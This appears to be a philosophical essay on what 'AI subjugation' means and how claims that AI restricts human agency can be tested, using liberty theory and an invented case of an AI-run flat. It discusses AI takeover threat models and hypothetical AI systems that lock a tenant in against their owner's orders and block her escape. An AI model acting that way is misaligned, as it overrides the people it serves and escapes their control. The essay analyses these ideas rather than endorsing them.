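# AI Subjugation: How to Define It and How to Test Claims That an AI Restricts Human Agency

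## The question and the words it uses

AI subjugation is the idea that artificial intelligence systems could come to hold people in a subordinate position, in which the systems settle matters that people used to settle for themselves. Writers on the risks of AI use the word alongside "enslave", "dominate", "disempower" and "take over", often as if the five were interchangeable. The worry is more than half a century old. It now turns up in philosophy journals, in surveys of experts and in the risk reports of large companies. Most of those who raise it do not state which actions people could no longer take. (Whether humans subjugate AI systems is a different question, and it depends on whether such systems have interests at all.)

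The omission matters because two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether AI subjugates anybody in it. A remark in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, shows how. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, told the magazine that if computers ran a nation's economy or its nuclear defences, people might never get control back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." The article also reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him on that forecast.

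The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that a pet is a slave, however kind its owner. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez describes a life much like a pet's and sees no catastrophe in it. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and was entered in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It responds to the argument that agents much more intelligent than humans would plausibly have reasons to seek "power over humans" if they had the wrong objectives. The best-known statement of that argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021).

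Brennan-Marquez grants that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level ability or better, might have goals that differ from its makers'. He then asks how powerful agents with conflicting goals usually coexist. Sometimes they trade benefits, as humans do with the bees that pollinate their crops. Sometimes they avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most often one side ignores the other, as humans do with plankton. Subjugation and eradication are rare by comparison. He argues that an AGI's superior ability would not change the odds, because whatever made it easier to subjugate humans would also make it easier to avoid them or cooperate with them. He concludes that AGI is quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humanity.

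The step about ability has a gap. He argues that strong groups leave weak ones alone partly because the weak retaliate and subvert. An AGI far ahead of humans would have less of that to fear, so its ability would change the relative costs after all. The way he sorts the outcomes is a more instructive problem. He counts domestication as a mutual benefit, in which an AGI might "farm" humans for what they offer now or might offer later. He says this need not be a catastrophe and could leave people flourishing more than they would by their own efforts. His example is the Bengal cat, which no longer has to spend its energy looking for food.

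Sparrow and Brennan-Marquez can both accept that the cat is fed and that its owner is kind. They disagree about what to call the arrangement. Brennan-Marquez says only that domestication is not catastrophic. He never says outright that a domesticated human would not be subjugated, but his scheme lists domestication as an alternative to subjugation. If domestication were counted as a form of subjugation instead, the probability of subjugation would rise, even though nobody's predictions about future events had changed.

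### Agency, autonomy, freedom, control and power

Work that tries to be systematic also defines its terms loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. One of the risks its 272 experts considered was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition combines the delegation of key decisions to AI, AI decisions that diminish human control, a feeling of disempowerment, an inability to shape a fulfilling life, and mental enfeeblement. Some of these can occur without the others. For example, someone who lets software prepare her tax return has delegated a decision and may feel more powerful as a result.

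The experts' comments differed accordingly. One imagined AI corporations selling data to a government for surveillance. Another expected people to lose track of millions of interacting AI agents. A third pointed to losses above $10,000 that had already occurred by 2025. A fourth kept a 10% probability of catastrophe if the world carries on as it is, and 5% with pragmatic precautions. It is hard to know what an average of such answers would measure.

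Companies' concerns vary in the same way. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, lists three corporate statements under a nearly identical definition. IBM worries about people's ability to think critically, make choices and act independently. Palantir wants to preserve moral agency and culpability, meaning that somebody must remain answerable. Salesforce is concerned that an AI system could send emails without a sales manager's approval. A manager who lost the chance to check an email could still have every ability IBM lists.

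Seven terms need to be distinguished. *Agency* is the power to form aims, choose among actions and bring about results by acting. A woman uses her agency when she decides to visit her sister, takes the train rather than the bus, and arrives. Philosophers often define agency slightly differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. For judging whether someone has lost agency, the power matters more than its exercise, because a sleeping person still has the power without exercising it.

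*Autonomy* means governing oneself by one's own beliefs and values. Suppose a student gives up chemistry for law because her parents have lied to her about her chemistry marks. She forms an aim, chooses a course and gets the degree, so her agency is intact, but her autonomy is impaired because she acted on a false belief her parents gave her. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, makes a similar distinction. It counts a user as "situationally disempowered" if she ends up with a distorted view of reality, or with judgments and actions that are not authentically hers. Both can happen without any loss of her underlying capacities. The study defines disempowerment before measuring it, on the ground that it can't be measured without a definition.

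*Freedom*, as a first approximation, is the absence of an obstacle to something a person might do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* opens with a driver who turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads, with nobody forcing or stopping her. She looks free, but a passion she would rather be rid of controls every turn. The entry sets out two views of her case. On one, liberty depends on how many options she has; on the other, it depends more on choosing the right options for the right reasons. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called these negative and positive liberty in 1958. Much of what the second view adds to having options is autonomy, and a separate word for it lets us say that the driver could have turned either way but was not governing herself.

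*Control* is the ability to determine what a thing or process does, including the ability to stop it. A bus passenger chose her destination and is free to travel there, but she does not control the bus. People routinely give up control in this way without complaint. If the driver will not let her off, however, she also loses the freedom to go where she chose.

*Power-over* is the ability to make others act as they otherwise would not, as when a manager can make a clerk stay late. *Power-to* is the ability to do a broad range of things oneself. Being able to drive, read a contract and draw on savings, for example, gives a person more ways to spend a Saturday or leave a job. A person's power-to can grow while others gain power over them. A conscript may learn to fly aeroplanes in the same months that his officers gain the ability to send him anywhere. This distinction is one reason people debating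 AI fail to address each other's concerns. Carlsmith is concerned about agents that seek power over humans. A promise that humans would flourish is about their welfare, and perhaps their power-to, so it doesn't answer that concern.

*Disempowerment* is the widest term in use. It covers any loss of power by humans, which the philosopher Adam Bales divides into three kinds, and subjugation is only one form of it. Some writers set a high bar. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that the survivors lose meaningful influence and also every realistic means of restoring it, so that dependence or a temporary handover does not qualify. The paper expresses effective human agency at a time $t$ as a number,

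$$H_{\text{agency}}(t) \in [0, 1],$$

where 0 means no meaningful agency and 1 means strong human influence "under the chosen assessment". Those last words carry most of the difficulty. Before anyone can assign a number, somebody has to choose whose influence counts, and influence over what.

### MacCallum's three-place form

A way of making such choices explicit has existed since the 1960s. According to MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, every intelligible claim about the freedom of an agent has three parts, even when the speaker mentions only one or two:

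> *x* is (or is not) free from *y* to do or become *z*.

Here *x* is a person or group, *y* is a preventing condition such as a constraint, interference or barrier, and *z* is an action or a condition of character or circumstance. Speakers leave out terms they expect listeners to infer from context, which causes confusion when listeners infer different ones.

In MacCallum's example, a man named Smith is free to leave the country in the sense that no law forbids it, but he may have promised somebody to stay, his job may keep him, or he may lack the fare. Whether "Smith is free to leave" is true, misleading or false depends on which of these count as obstacles, and thinking about the word "free" will not settle that. MacCallum treated "freedom from hunger" in the same way. The politicians who used the phrase wanted a world without the economic and political barriers that keep people hungry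 despite their efforts to eat. They did not want to take hunger away from a dieter who may welcome it or a hunger striker who seeks it. The Bengal cat in Brennan-Marquez's example is without hunger because its bowl is full, but the example does not address the separate question of whether anything prevents the cat from feeding itself.

MacCallum used the argument to challenge the division between negative and positive liberty. In his view, "freedom from" and "freedom to" are two parts of every claim about freedom, and philosophers who seem to hold rival concepts of it actually disagree about what may fill the three places. He attributed much of the confusion to the question "When are men free?", which assumes that a person can be free or unfree without further specification. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, a lecture to the British Academy, the historian Skinner called the belief in a single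 formula one of the most widely accepted claims in current discussions of liberty, but he disputed it. A reader can use the formula to check what somebody is claiming without deciding whether it captures everything people have meant by liberty.

"AI will subjugate us" has the same fault as the bare question. In MacCallum's form, it is the claim that some obstacle makes some people unfree to do a particular thing. The people might be all of humanity, the citizens of one state or the staff of one warehouse. The obstacle might be a locked door, a refused payment, a false belief or the mere presence of a machine that could step in. The thing they are not free to do might be leaving, earning a living, voting or switching the machine off.

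Minsky's remark fits the form fairly well. The people are the citizens of a country whose economy or defences run on computers. The obstacle is the harm that a shutdown would cause, which Minsky compared to cutting off a country's food supply. The action is taking back control. Investigators can check whether a manual fallback exists and try it on part of the system. But as Darrach reported, American telephone networks, power grids, airlines and food distribution already faced breakdown in 1970 if anyone disconnected their computers. On this reading, Americans were already unfree to do without the machines, yet hardly anyone would say that the telephone exchange had subjugated them. Either subjugation requires more than prohibitive harm from switching the machines off, or the word applies far more widely than its users suppose.

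Domestication is less well specified, because Brennan-Marquez fills only one of the three places. He names the people and what they would gain, but no obstacle and no action that they would lose. In another of his examples, an AGI that wants rare orchids enlists humans to find them. He does not specify whether they can refuse, so they could be either employees or conscripts.

A restriction can also remove one freedom while adding another. MacCallum imagined a town where cars have right of way everywhere, until a new rule obliges Smith to cross only at marked crossings but gives him priority there. Smith loses the freedom to cross where he likes but is freed from the duty to wait for traffic at the crossings. An AI system that blocks suspicious payments might do something similar for a bank's customers, and the form lets us record the loss and the gain separately. MacCallum also warned that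 whether an interference is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is an interference at all. For example, a car that will not start for a drunk driver interferes with his driving, even though the interference is justified.

The main definitions of subjugation fill these places differently. A definition by list fixes the third in advance by naming things that a person must be unable to do to count as subjugated. Under a definition by domination, another's power to interfere can be the obstacle even if nobody ever uses it, as long as the person exposed to it does not control it. Under a definition by distorted belief and desire, the obstacle is inside the person's mind. MacCallum thought an obstacle could be internal, but that this claim needs extra argument, because ignorance and passion are not obviously restraints and because it raises the question of which wants belong to the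 real person.

### Ana's flat

An invented case makes these disputes more concrete. Ana lives in a flat where an AI system unlocks the front door, approves payments from her account and relays every message she sends or receives. She gives it instructions in ordinary speech. The basic case leaves open whether the system has ever refused her anything, who could overrule it, and what she believes about it.

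Nobody can tell from these facts whether the system subjugates Ana, but narrower claims can be assessed. "Ana is not free, because of the lock, to leave the flat after midnight" is true or false, and she can find out which by asking for the door to open at one in the morning. "Ana is not free, because of how the system handles her messages, to make up her own mind about her brother" has the same three parts, but it is much harder to check because she has no similarly direct test.

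## What counts as a restriction, and who can impose one

A restriction removes or worsens a person's options and can be traced to a source other than that person. Suppose Ana asks for the door to open at one in the morning and it stays shut. She can't leave, but this alone doesn't show that anyone or anything has restricted her, because a rusted bolt could also keep the door shut. To show that something restricts Ana, we have to establish how her options changed and where the change came from, and philosophers disagree about how to do either.

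### The man in the locked room

John Locke used a thought experiment in the seventeenth century to separate what people can do from what they want to do. In *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he has longed to see. When the man wakes, he gladly stays. Locke thought the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he preferred to. Liberty for Locke is the power to do an action or hold back from it, whichever one's mind prefers, so it depends on the option the man ignores as much as on the one he takes.

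Ana could be in the same position without knowing it. A log with no refusals is weak evidence that she is free, since she may never have asked for anything the system would refuse. Her contentment is even weaker evidence. People can also believe they are restricted when they are free. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, quotes an example from the political philosopher Matthew Kramer, in which Bob abducts Kathy and puts her in a shed but forgets to lock it. Kathy assumes the door is locked and never tries it. According to Kramer, she is free to leave but fails to use her freedom.

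The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* argues that the man's choice in Locke's example can be a cause of his staying even though the lock would have kept him there anyway, because one outcome can have two sufficient causes. It is harder to say whether a person who knows that the door is locked stays voluntarily, because people may not be able to choose to refrain from something they know to be impossible. But nobody in the dispute thinks that the person is at liberty to go.

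### Being unable and being unfree

Locke thought that being unable to act, or to avoid acting, is a lack of liberty whatever the cause. On his view, a paralysed man lacks liberty to walk, and a man falling from a broken bridge lacks liberty not to fall. Berlin defined negative liberty more narrowly, as the absence of interference by other people. *On Freedom and Constraints* (Brookes, 2025) recounts his view that mere incapacity takes away no political liberty. On Berlin's account, a woman is unfree to reach her flat if her landlord has bricked up the stairs, but merely unable to reach it if she can't climb them because she has broken her leg.

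Most writers in Berlin's tradition keep this distinction because they fear that without it every limit set by nature would become a political grievance. Brookes thinks they draw it in the wrong place and argues that any inability should count as unfreedom, whatever its cause. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs also treat freedom as ability. Their approach suits anyone who only wants to know how much Ana can still do, since that doesn't depend on why she can't do the rest. But a claim that an AI system has taken something from her is a claim about causes, so it needs the distinction. The cause also affects the remedy, since a locksmith can fix a rusted bolt but somebody has to defend or repeal a rule about midnight.

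### Locks, threats and prices

The strictest view of what can restrict a person goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Kramer have developed it in recent decades. For Kramer, a person is free to do something if and only if nothing prevents her from doing it. A locked door clearly prevents someone from going through it, but it is less clear that a mugger with a knife prevents his victim from keeping her wallet, because she can refuse to hand it over and take the consequences. Hobbes concluded that fear and liberty are compatible, and Steiner likewise holds that neither threats nor offers take away liberty.

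Carter and Kramer keep the prevention criterion but avoid that conclusion by considering combinations of actions. In Garnett's example, he may be free to go to the park and free to go to the beach, but not free to visit both in one day if they are far apart in opposite directions. Likewise, the mugger's victim can keep her wallet or stay unhurt, but the mugger prevents her from doing both.

Suppose Ana's system charges her five dollars each time it opens the door. On Steiner's view, she is free to leave as long as she can pay. If her account is empty, the charge works like a lock. Carter and Kramer can say that even a rich Ana loses the option of going out with all her money. That loss grows with the charge, because each extra dollar reduces what she could have done once outside. Their version is better for judging software, because software can charge for or delay almost anything without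 forbidding it.

Garnett argues that unfreedom involves more than prevention. In his main example, A implants a chip in B's heart that lets A kill B at will, and uses it to make B obey every order. After five years the chip fails without anyone noticing, and B obeys for five more. Once the chip has failed, nothing prevents B from disobeying and surviving, so a pure prevention view implies that B is free from then on. A defender of that view can reply that ignorance restricts people only when it is hard to overcome, and that B could find out the truth by disobeying once. But B expects disobedience to be fatal, so finding out is "easy" only in the sense that the attempt would succeed.

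Garnett concludes that B suffers from two separate evils in the first five years, blocked opportunities and subjection to A's will, and that only the subjection continues after the chip breaks. This report calls the first restriction and the second interference. An empty threat is interference because it misrepresents B's options, but it is not a restriction because it removes none of them. Ana's system would interfere with her in the same way if it threatened to freeze her account for going out after midnight but had no means of doing so. Manipulating what she wants would also control her without closing any option.

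### Threats, offers and the baseline

Whether a charge for opening the door makes Ana worse off depends on what her situation is compared with. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) made the choice of comparison central to the subject of coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick held, roughly, that P coerces Q into not doing A when P, aiming to keep Q from doing A, credibly tells Q that doing A will bring a consequence from P that makes A worse for Q than not doing it, and Q refrains partly to avoid that consequence.

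By this definition, a system that simply locks the door restricts Ana without coercing her. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's essay, lists his reasons for distinguishing coercion from unfreedom. Someone who does not know that the police would catch and punish him for robbing a bank is unfree to rob it, though nobody has coerced him. Conversely, someone who gives in to a bluff has been coerced, even though he was free to do otherwise.

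In both a threat and an offer, P says that P will do one thing if and only if Q does another. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell threats from offers, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. A passer-by who keeps her valuables can usually expect no harm, so the robber's proposal makes her worse off and is a threat. A customer who declines to buy a holiday has no holiday, as before the salesman spoke, so the salesman's proposal is an offer.

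Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but all three adjectives are ambiguous. In his best-known example, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which correctly makes the owner's proposal a threat. Michael Gorr then asked why the recipient's preferences should count only in such cases. But if they count everywhere, a customer who would like free electricity can complain of coercion when the company threatens to cut her off for not paying.

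Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion*, which became the standard treatment, defines coercion in moral terms. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, and it coerces if she has no reasonable choice except to give in. This account fits most legal disputes about contracts and consent, but it makes justified coercion hard to describe, because a police officer who lawfully threatens a burglar with arrest wrongs nobody. Nozick's later theory of freedom similarly tied unfreedom to the violation of rights. Brookes reports that G. A. Cohen objected to that theory by making MacCallum's point that a justified interference is still an interference.

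Harry Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is the situation that remains when the proposer's own contribution is taken away. It requires neither predictions nor rights. A second handout titled *Coercion* (2026) gives his reason for rejecting Nozick's baseline, which is that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, yet is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's baseline also handles the slave case without any moral premise, because there would be no beating if the owner did nothing.

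Whether the five-dollar charge counts as a restriction depends on the baseline. On the predictive baseline, if the door was free last week, the charge is worse than Ana could have predicted. After a year of charges she expects them, and if they rose slightly each month, even a fifty-dollar charge could eventually count as normal. On a moral baseline, it matters only whether she is entitled to leave her own home without paying. On the subtraction baseline, the answer depends on what we imagine in the system's place. With an ordinary key, Ana would have left for free, but if removing the system leaves a motorised door that nobody can open, she is better off with the system whatever it charges. When a system replaces something familiar, the most sensible default is to compare it with what it replaced, and anyone who uses a different baseline should say so.

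Leaving aside who is responsible, these are the verdicts on four versions of the flat:

| What the system does | Steiner | Carter and Kramer | Baseline views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the door | Restricts Ana | Restricts Ana | Restricts her if she could otherwise leave |
| Charges $5 to open it | Restricts her only if she cannot pay | Restricts her slightly | Depends on whether free exit is the baseline |
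| Declines to book a taxi | No restriction if she can book one herself | No restriction if she can book one herself as cheaply | No restriction unless booking was normal or owed |
| Keeps it shut at night at her request | Restricts her | Restricts her | Depends on whether her request is part of the baseline |

Coercion can also be defined without a baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* attributes the need for a baseline to the practice, common since Nozick, of defining coercion by how the victim's situation changes. Older accounts focused on the coercer and its ability to enforce decisions on people who resist. Applied to Ana, that approach starts with what the system could do if she disobeyed it, which is closer to a question about domination than about restriction.

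### When a refusal restricts

An AI system's refusal to help can restrict a person if the system also controls her other ways of getting what she wants. Suppose Ana needs to get to the station. If a neighbour refuses to drive her, her other options are unchanged. The same is true if an AI system refuses to book her a taxi but she can still book one herself. But if the system relays all her messages, approves all her payments, and also refuses to pass her request to the taxi firm, she has no way to get a taxi. She could book one if she had an ordinary telephone instead of the system, so the restriction comes from the combination of the refusal and the system's control over her messages.

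A sole provider's refusal restricts someone when the provider closed off the alternatives or owed the help, but being the only provider is not always enough. Nozick discussed a boatman who names a price for saving a drowning man. Without the boatman the man would drown anyway, so a refusal, however wicked, would leave him no worse off than the boatman found him. The refusal would restrict him if the boatman had first chased away the other boats.

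Dependence can close those routes slowly. Nozick described an addict whose regular supplier suddenly won't sell to him unless he beats somebody up. Nozick thought this was a threat, but that the same proposal from a stranger would be only an offer. The handout on Nozick questions this distinction and compares the supplier with a baker who raises the price of bread after a year. It would help to know how the addiction began. If the supplier created it with free doses, the addict would have needed no drugs without him, and withholding them completes a harm that the free doses started.

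Ana's case has the same structure if the system advised her to give up her telephone and then handled all her calls for three years. In that case, its refusal today leaves her worse off than if she had never used it. If she instead let the telephone contract lapse because the system was more convenient, part of the loss is her own doing, and the claim that the system restricts her is weaker. So an investigator would need to know whether the system or its seller discouraged the alternatives, and whether Ana could get them back within a day or two.

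A duty to help can also turn inaction into a restriction. In "Constraints on Freedom" (1983), the political philosopher David Miller imagined that the wind blows his door shut and locks him in. A man whose job is to check the rooms has gone off on a private errand, and a passer-by hears Miller calling but is too busy to stop. Miller held that only the first man makes him unfree, although either could have opened the door. By the same reasoning, a system that a landlord installs as the tenants' means of calling for transport restricts them when it fails to call, while a music player that can't order a taxi does not. The drawback of this approach is that people who disagree about what the system has a duty to do for a tenant will also disagree about whether it has restricted her.

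### Asking for the door to stay shut

A shut door may not restrict Ana if she asked for it to be shut. Locke described a drinker who sees that he is losing his health and money, resolves between bouts to stop, and returns to the tavern when the thirst comes back. Such a man might sensibly ask a friend to hold his wallet. Suppose Ana gambles at night and regrets it. One afternoon she tells the system to keep the door shut from midnight until six, and at two in the morning she orders it to open the door.

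On Locke's definition, and on any prevention view, Ana is not at liberty to leave at two, whatever she said in the afternoon. But a restriction has to come from a source other than the person. If the system is only carrying out her instruction, the source is Ana, and it would be odd for her to complain that the system holds her captive. This defence fails if she gave the instruction under pressure or on false information, or if the system goes beyond what she asked. She wanted protection from the casino, so a system that keeps the door shut when there is smoke in the hall, or when her sister needs her at the hospital, is no longer carrying out her plan.

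The hardest part is deciding how she can change her mind. The instruction would be useless if she could cancel it instantly at two in the morning, but if she could never cancel it, she would be bound for life by a decision she made one afternoon. A cancellation that takes effect the next day preserves most of what she wanted. It must not need the system's approval, or she would be asking for permission rather than giving an instruction. Once a valid cancellation has taken effect, keeping the door shut restricts her, whatever she agreed to before.

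Broad consent needs more care than a single instruction. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who fills each position. He has power over them, but he has their consent and uses it for their good, and Bales thinks it would be wrong to say that he disempowers them. The players did not approve each decision in advance, but they can see how he uses his power and can presumably leave the team. If Ana tells the system to "run my evenings", her consent covers decisions she has not foreseen, so it excuses less than a single instruction would unless she can see what the system is doing and stop it.

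### Who has to answer for the obstacle

Even though Ana has lost an option, a claim that she was restricted must identify the source of the restriction. Writers who follow Berlin's remark about "deliberate interference" count an obstacle as a restriction only if somebody intended it. J. P. Day defended this view with the example of an employer who locks his secretary in the office overnight. Day said the employer has violated her liberty if he meant to punish her, but not if he forgot she was there. Kramer replied with a case in which someone locks a room to trap one person, unaware that another is also inside. On the intention view, the lock makes only the intended captive unfree, though neither can get out.

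Miller answered that an obstacle restricts freedom when a person can be held morally responsible for it. By responsible, he meant that the person owes a justification, which may turn out to be good. In his locked-room example, someone who shuts the door without checking for occupants is responsible through negligence. Someone who checks properly but misses Miller because he is hiding in a cupboard has caused the obstacle but is not responsible for it, so Miller is unable to leave but is not unfree. Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, defends a responsibility view by arguing that indifference to people is as disrespectful as ill will. Indifference is relevant to AI, since a system may lock people in only because nobody told it to take account of them.

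The intention view would also excuse much that results from many people's separate choices. The economist Friedrich Hayek used it to argue that a free market does not restrict the poor, since no one intends the overall result. If every landlord in a city bought the same door system, tenants could not find a flat without one, even though no landlord intended that. Brookes replies to Hayek that people can foresee results they don't intend, and that this is often enough to make them answerable.

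Miller's test has an awkward consequence for advanced AI. Suppose Ana's landlord and the system's makers took every reasonable precaution, but the system locked her in anyway. Like the man who checked the room properly, no human here is responsible. Unless the system itself can be responsible, Ana is merely unable to leave, not unfree, just as if the wind had shut the door. The test therefore counts her as less unfree the more careful the humans were, even though she is locked in either way.

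In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Philip Pettit separates obstacles that impose another's will on a person's choice from obstacles that only deprive her of the means to make it. A jailer is an obstacle of the first kind, while illness, poverty and a fallen tree are obstacles of the second. Pettit also puts accidental obstruction by another person in the second kind, so he and Miller disagree about the careless door-shutter. Only obstacles of the first kind put someone under another's control. In the case of Ana's landlord and his well-tested system, the answer under Pettit's distinction depends entirely on whether the system has anything that could count as a will.

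### The argument that an AI cannot subjugate anyone

Some people would answer at once that it has not, and that talk of subjugation by AI is therefore a confusion. Set out in full, their argument runs:

1. To subjugate people is to subject them to another's will.
2. Only a conscious being can have a will.
3. No AI system is conscious, and none could be.
4. Therefore no AI system can subjugate anyone.

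The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. The first matches ordinary usage, since nobody says that a flood has subjugated the town it traps. But it fits best with a definition by domination, because definitions by list and by distorted belief and desire need not mention a subjugator's will.

Locke gives the second premise some support. He described willing as an act of the mind "knowingly exerting" its control over a person's actions, and he said that a tennis ball is not a free agent because we don't think of it as having thoughts or preferring motion to rest. But a tennis ball is a poor model for the systems in question, which may select actions because those actions promote a goal. Bales calls such systems goal-driven. On this reply, goal-directed behaviour is enough to count as a will for the purposes of the argument, whether or not the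 system has inner experience.

Bales considers an objection to calling such systems goal-driven. The philosopher John Haugeland held that computers lack understanding because they do not "give a damn", and some later writers think that giving a damn requires a body and a place in a social world. If having goals requires giving a damn, and AI systems can have neither a body nor such a place, then they have no goals. Caring is not quite the same as consciousness, but an objection based on either would have the same effect on the argument. Bales thinks the objection should shift our views without settling the matter. He cites Anthony Chemero, a critic of current systems, who allows that future models might be built to give a damn. Bales also doubts that the kind of goal-directedness that makes AI worrying depends on caring in Haugeland's sense.

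This last reply is the more important one, but it needs a limit, because a thermostat also acts to bring about a set result without subjecting a household to its will. A better test is whether the system counters Ana's attempts to get out. If the wind has shut the door, she can try the window, and the wind will not respond by blocking it. Suppose instead that the system locks the window when she approaches it, blocks her call to a locksmith and cancels the payment to a neighbour who offered to break the door down. Because it responds to each attempt, she has to plan around it as she would around a jailer, even if it feels nothing.

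Ana might no longer be able to complain that she is disrespected. Hindriks ties unfreedom to disrespect, and a system that cannot respect anyone may also be unable to disrespect them. If so, it can control Ana without insulting her. Someone who thinks subjugation is essentially a matter of insult can keep the second premise, but someone who thinks it is essentially a matter of control should drop it.

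The third premise combines the claim that no present AI system is conscious with the claim that none could be. The first would show at most that no AI subjugates anyone now. The conclusion that an AI *cannot* subjugate anyone depends on the second, which covers every system anybody might build, and there is no accepted test for machine consciousness that could support so general a claim.

Even if the argument were sound, a landlord could still subject Ana to his will through a machine that has none. If no human directs the machine, only the name for her situation would change. She would be just as restricted, as Locke's man is unable to leave the locked room no matter who or what locked it.

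### Tool, delegate or independent actor

The landlord's case shows why "the AI restricts Ana" can describe quite different situations. Suppose he orders that no tenant may leave after midnight, and the system carries out the order. The system is his *tool*, and he restricts her just as he would with a padlock. A clerk who tells her that "the computer won't allow it" is presenting a human decision as a mechanical one. At the level of whole societies, Bales similarly distinguishes people who use AI to seize power over everyone else from AI systems that seize it themselves. His paper is about the latter.

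Now suppose that the landlord only tells the system to keep the tenants safe, and it decides that Ana should stay in after midnight. The system is his *delegate*, because he gave it discretion over the means. The locked door may surprise him, but on Miller's view he can still be responsible for it, either because he handed over the decision without thinking about what might follow or because he was supposed to review it and didn't. A full account of the restriction has to include both his instruction and the system's choice, since the system could have carried out the same instruction differently.

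Finally, suppose the landlord has forbidden the system to lock anyone in, and it locks Ana in anyway. It is then acting *against instructions*. The humans involved may be negligent or blameless, but nobody gave it this decision to make. This is the only case in which the dispute about whether a machine can have a will makes much difference to who restricts her, because in the other two the restriction can be attributed to a human's will.

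Ana could learn a lot by phoning the landlord from a neighbour's flat. If he withdraws the rule and the door opens, the system was his tool. If he never made such a rule but can overrule the system's decision, it was his delegate. If he orders the door open and it stays shut, the system may be out of his control, though a faulty lock would look the same to Ana. An engineer would have to check whether the order reached the lock and what the system did with it.

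Even when everyone has the facts, it can be unclear whether a system is acting as a delegate or against instructions. The landlord may have told the system to keep the tenants safe and also to let them out whenever they ask. If a tenant asks to leave at one in the morning, when there is ice on the steps, the system cannot do both. Keeping the door shut follows the first instruction but disobeys the second, and the landlord never said which should come first.

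## Defining subjugation by what a person can no longer do

One way to define subjugation is to list things that people should be able to do or be, and then ask whether another party keeps someone from them. An investigator can check much of this by trying a door, phoning a relative or sending a payment. Philosophers have proposed such lists to describe what societies owe their members, and international courts and agencies use others to identify slavery and forced labour.

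### Fasting and starving

Amartya Sen distinguishes functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as reading a newspaper or being well nourished. A capability is something she is really able to do or be, whether or not she chooses it. Sen's standard example compares a wealthy person who fasts with a destitute person who starves. Both go without food, and their bodies may be in the same state, but only the one who fasts could eat. Similarly, a guest who stays in an unlocked room does just what the captive in Locke's locked room does, though only the guest could leave.

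Lacking a capability is not enough to make someone subjugated, because everyone lacks many capabilities. Few people can sail a yacht or sing Wagner, for example. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore added a list and a threshold. Her ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Bodily integrity includes moving freely, practical reason is the ability to form and examine a plan for one's own life, and control over one's environment covers both political participation and property. Her threshold is a minimum level of each capability that every person has a claim to reach.

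Nussbaum was describing what a decent society guarantees, and a flood can push people below her thresholds without subjugating them. A definition of subjugation also has to mention the source of the loss:

> Another party subjugates a person, in the list sense, when its power holds one or more of her listed capabilities below the threshold.

A party holds a person's capability below a threshold when the person could recover it if that party lost its power. A careless driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg pushes her below a threshold for two months, but he does not hold her there, because her leg would not heal any sooner if he lost his power.

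### London and Heidari's model

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, express the capability approach mathematically so that developers can use it to judge AI systems. They try to specify when a system really assists someone, and they treat coercion, deception, exploitation and domination as ways a system can fail to do so.

Their model describes a person $i$ with several ingredients. The vector $\vec{x}_i$ lists her resources, including money, housing and information, and $\mathcal{X}_i$ is the set of all the resource vectors she could obtain. Her characteristics, such as eyesight and literacy, are $\vec{c}_i$. The conditions of her society, such as where the libraries are and whom they admit, are $\vec{s}_i$. A pattern of use, $f$, is a way of turning all this into a life, and $F$ is the set of patterns she can choose from. The result is a vector of functionings:

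$$\vec{b}_i = f(\vec{x}_i; \vec{s}_i, \vec{c}_i)$$

An older woman's reading, for example, is one entry in $\vec{b}_i$. It takes a book, the sight and schooling to read it, a library that lets her in, and her decision to go there. If $B_i$ contains every functioning vector relevant to some plausible plan of life, her freedom is the set of those she can reach:

$$Q_i = \left\{ f(\vec{x}_i; \vec{s}_i, \vec{c}_i) \in B_i \mid f \in F, \ \vec{x}_i \in \mathcal{X}_i \right\}$$

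When Ana chooses, she can pick $f$ and $\vec{x}_i$ but must take her characteristics and her society as they are. An AI system can shrink $Q_i$ through any of the three inputs. Ana's system changes her resources if it refuses a payment. It changes her characteristics if it does all her planning until she forgets how to plan. Her social conditions change if every landlord in the city installs such a system.

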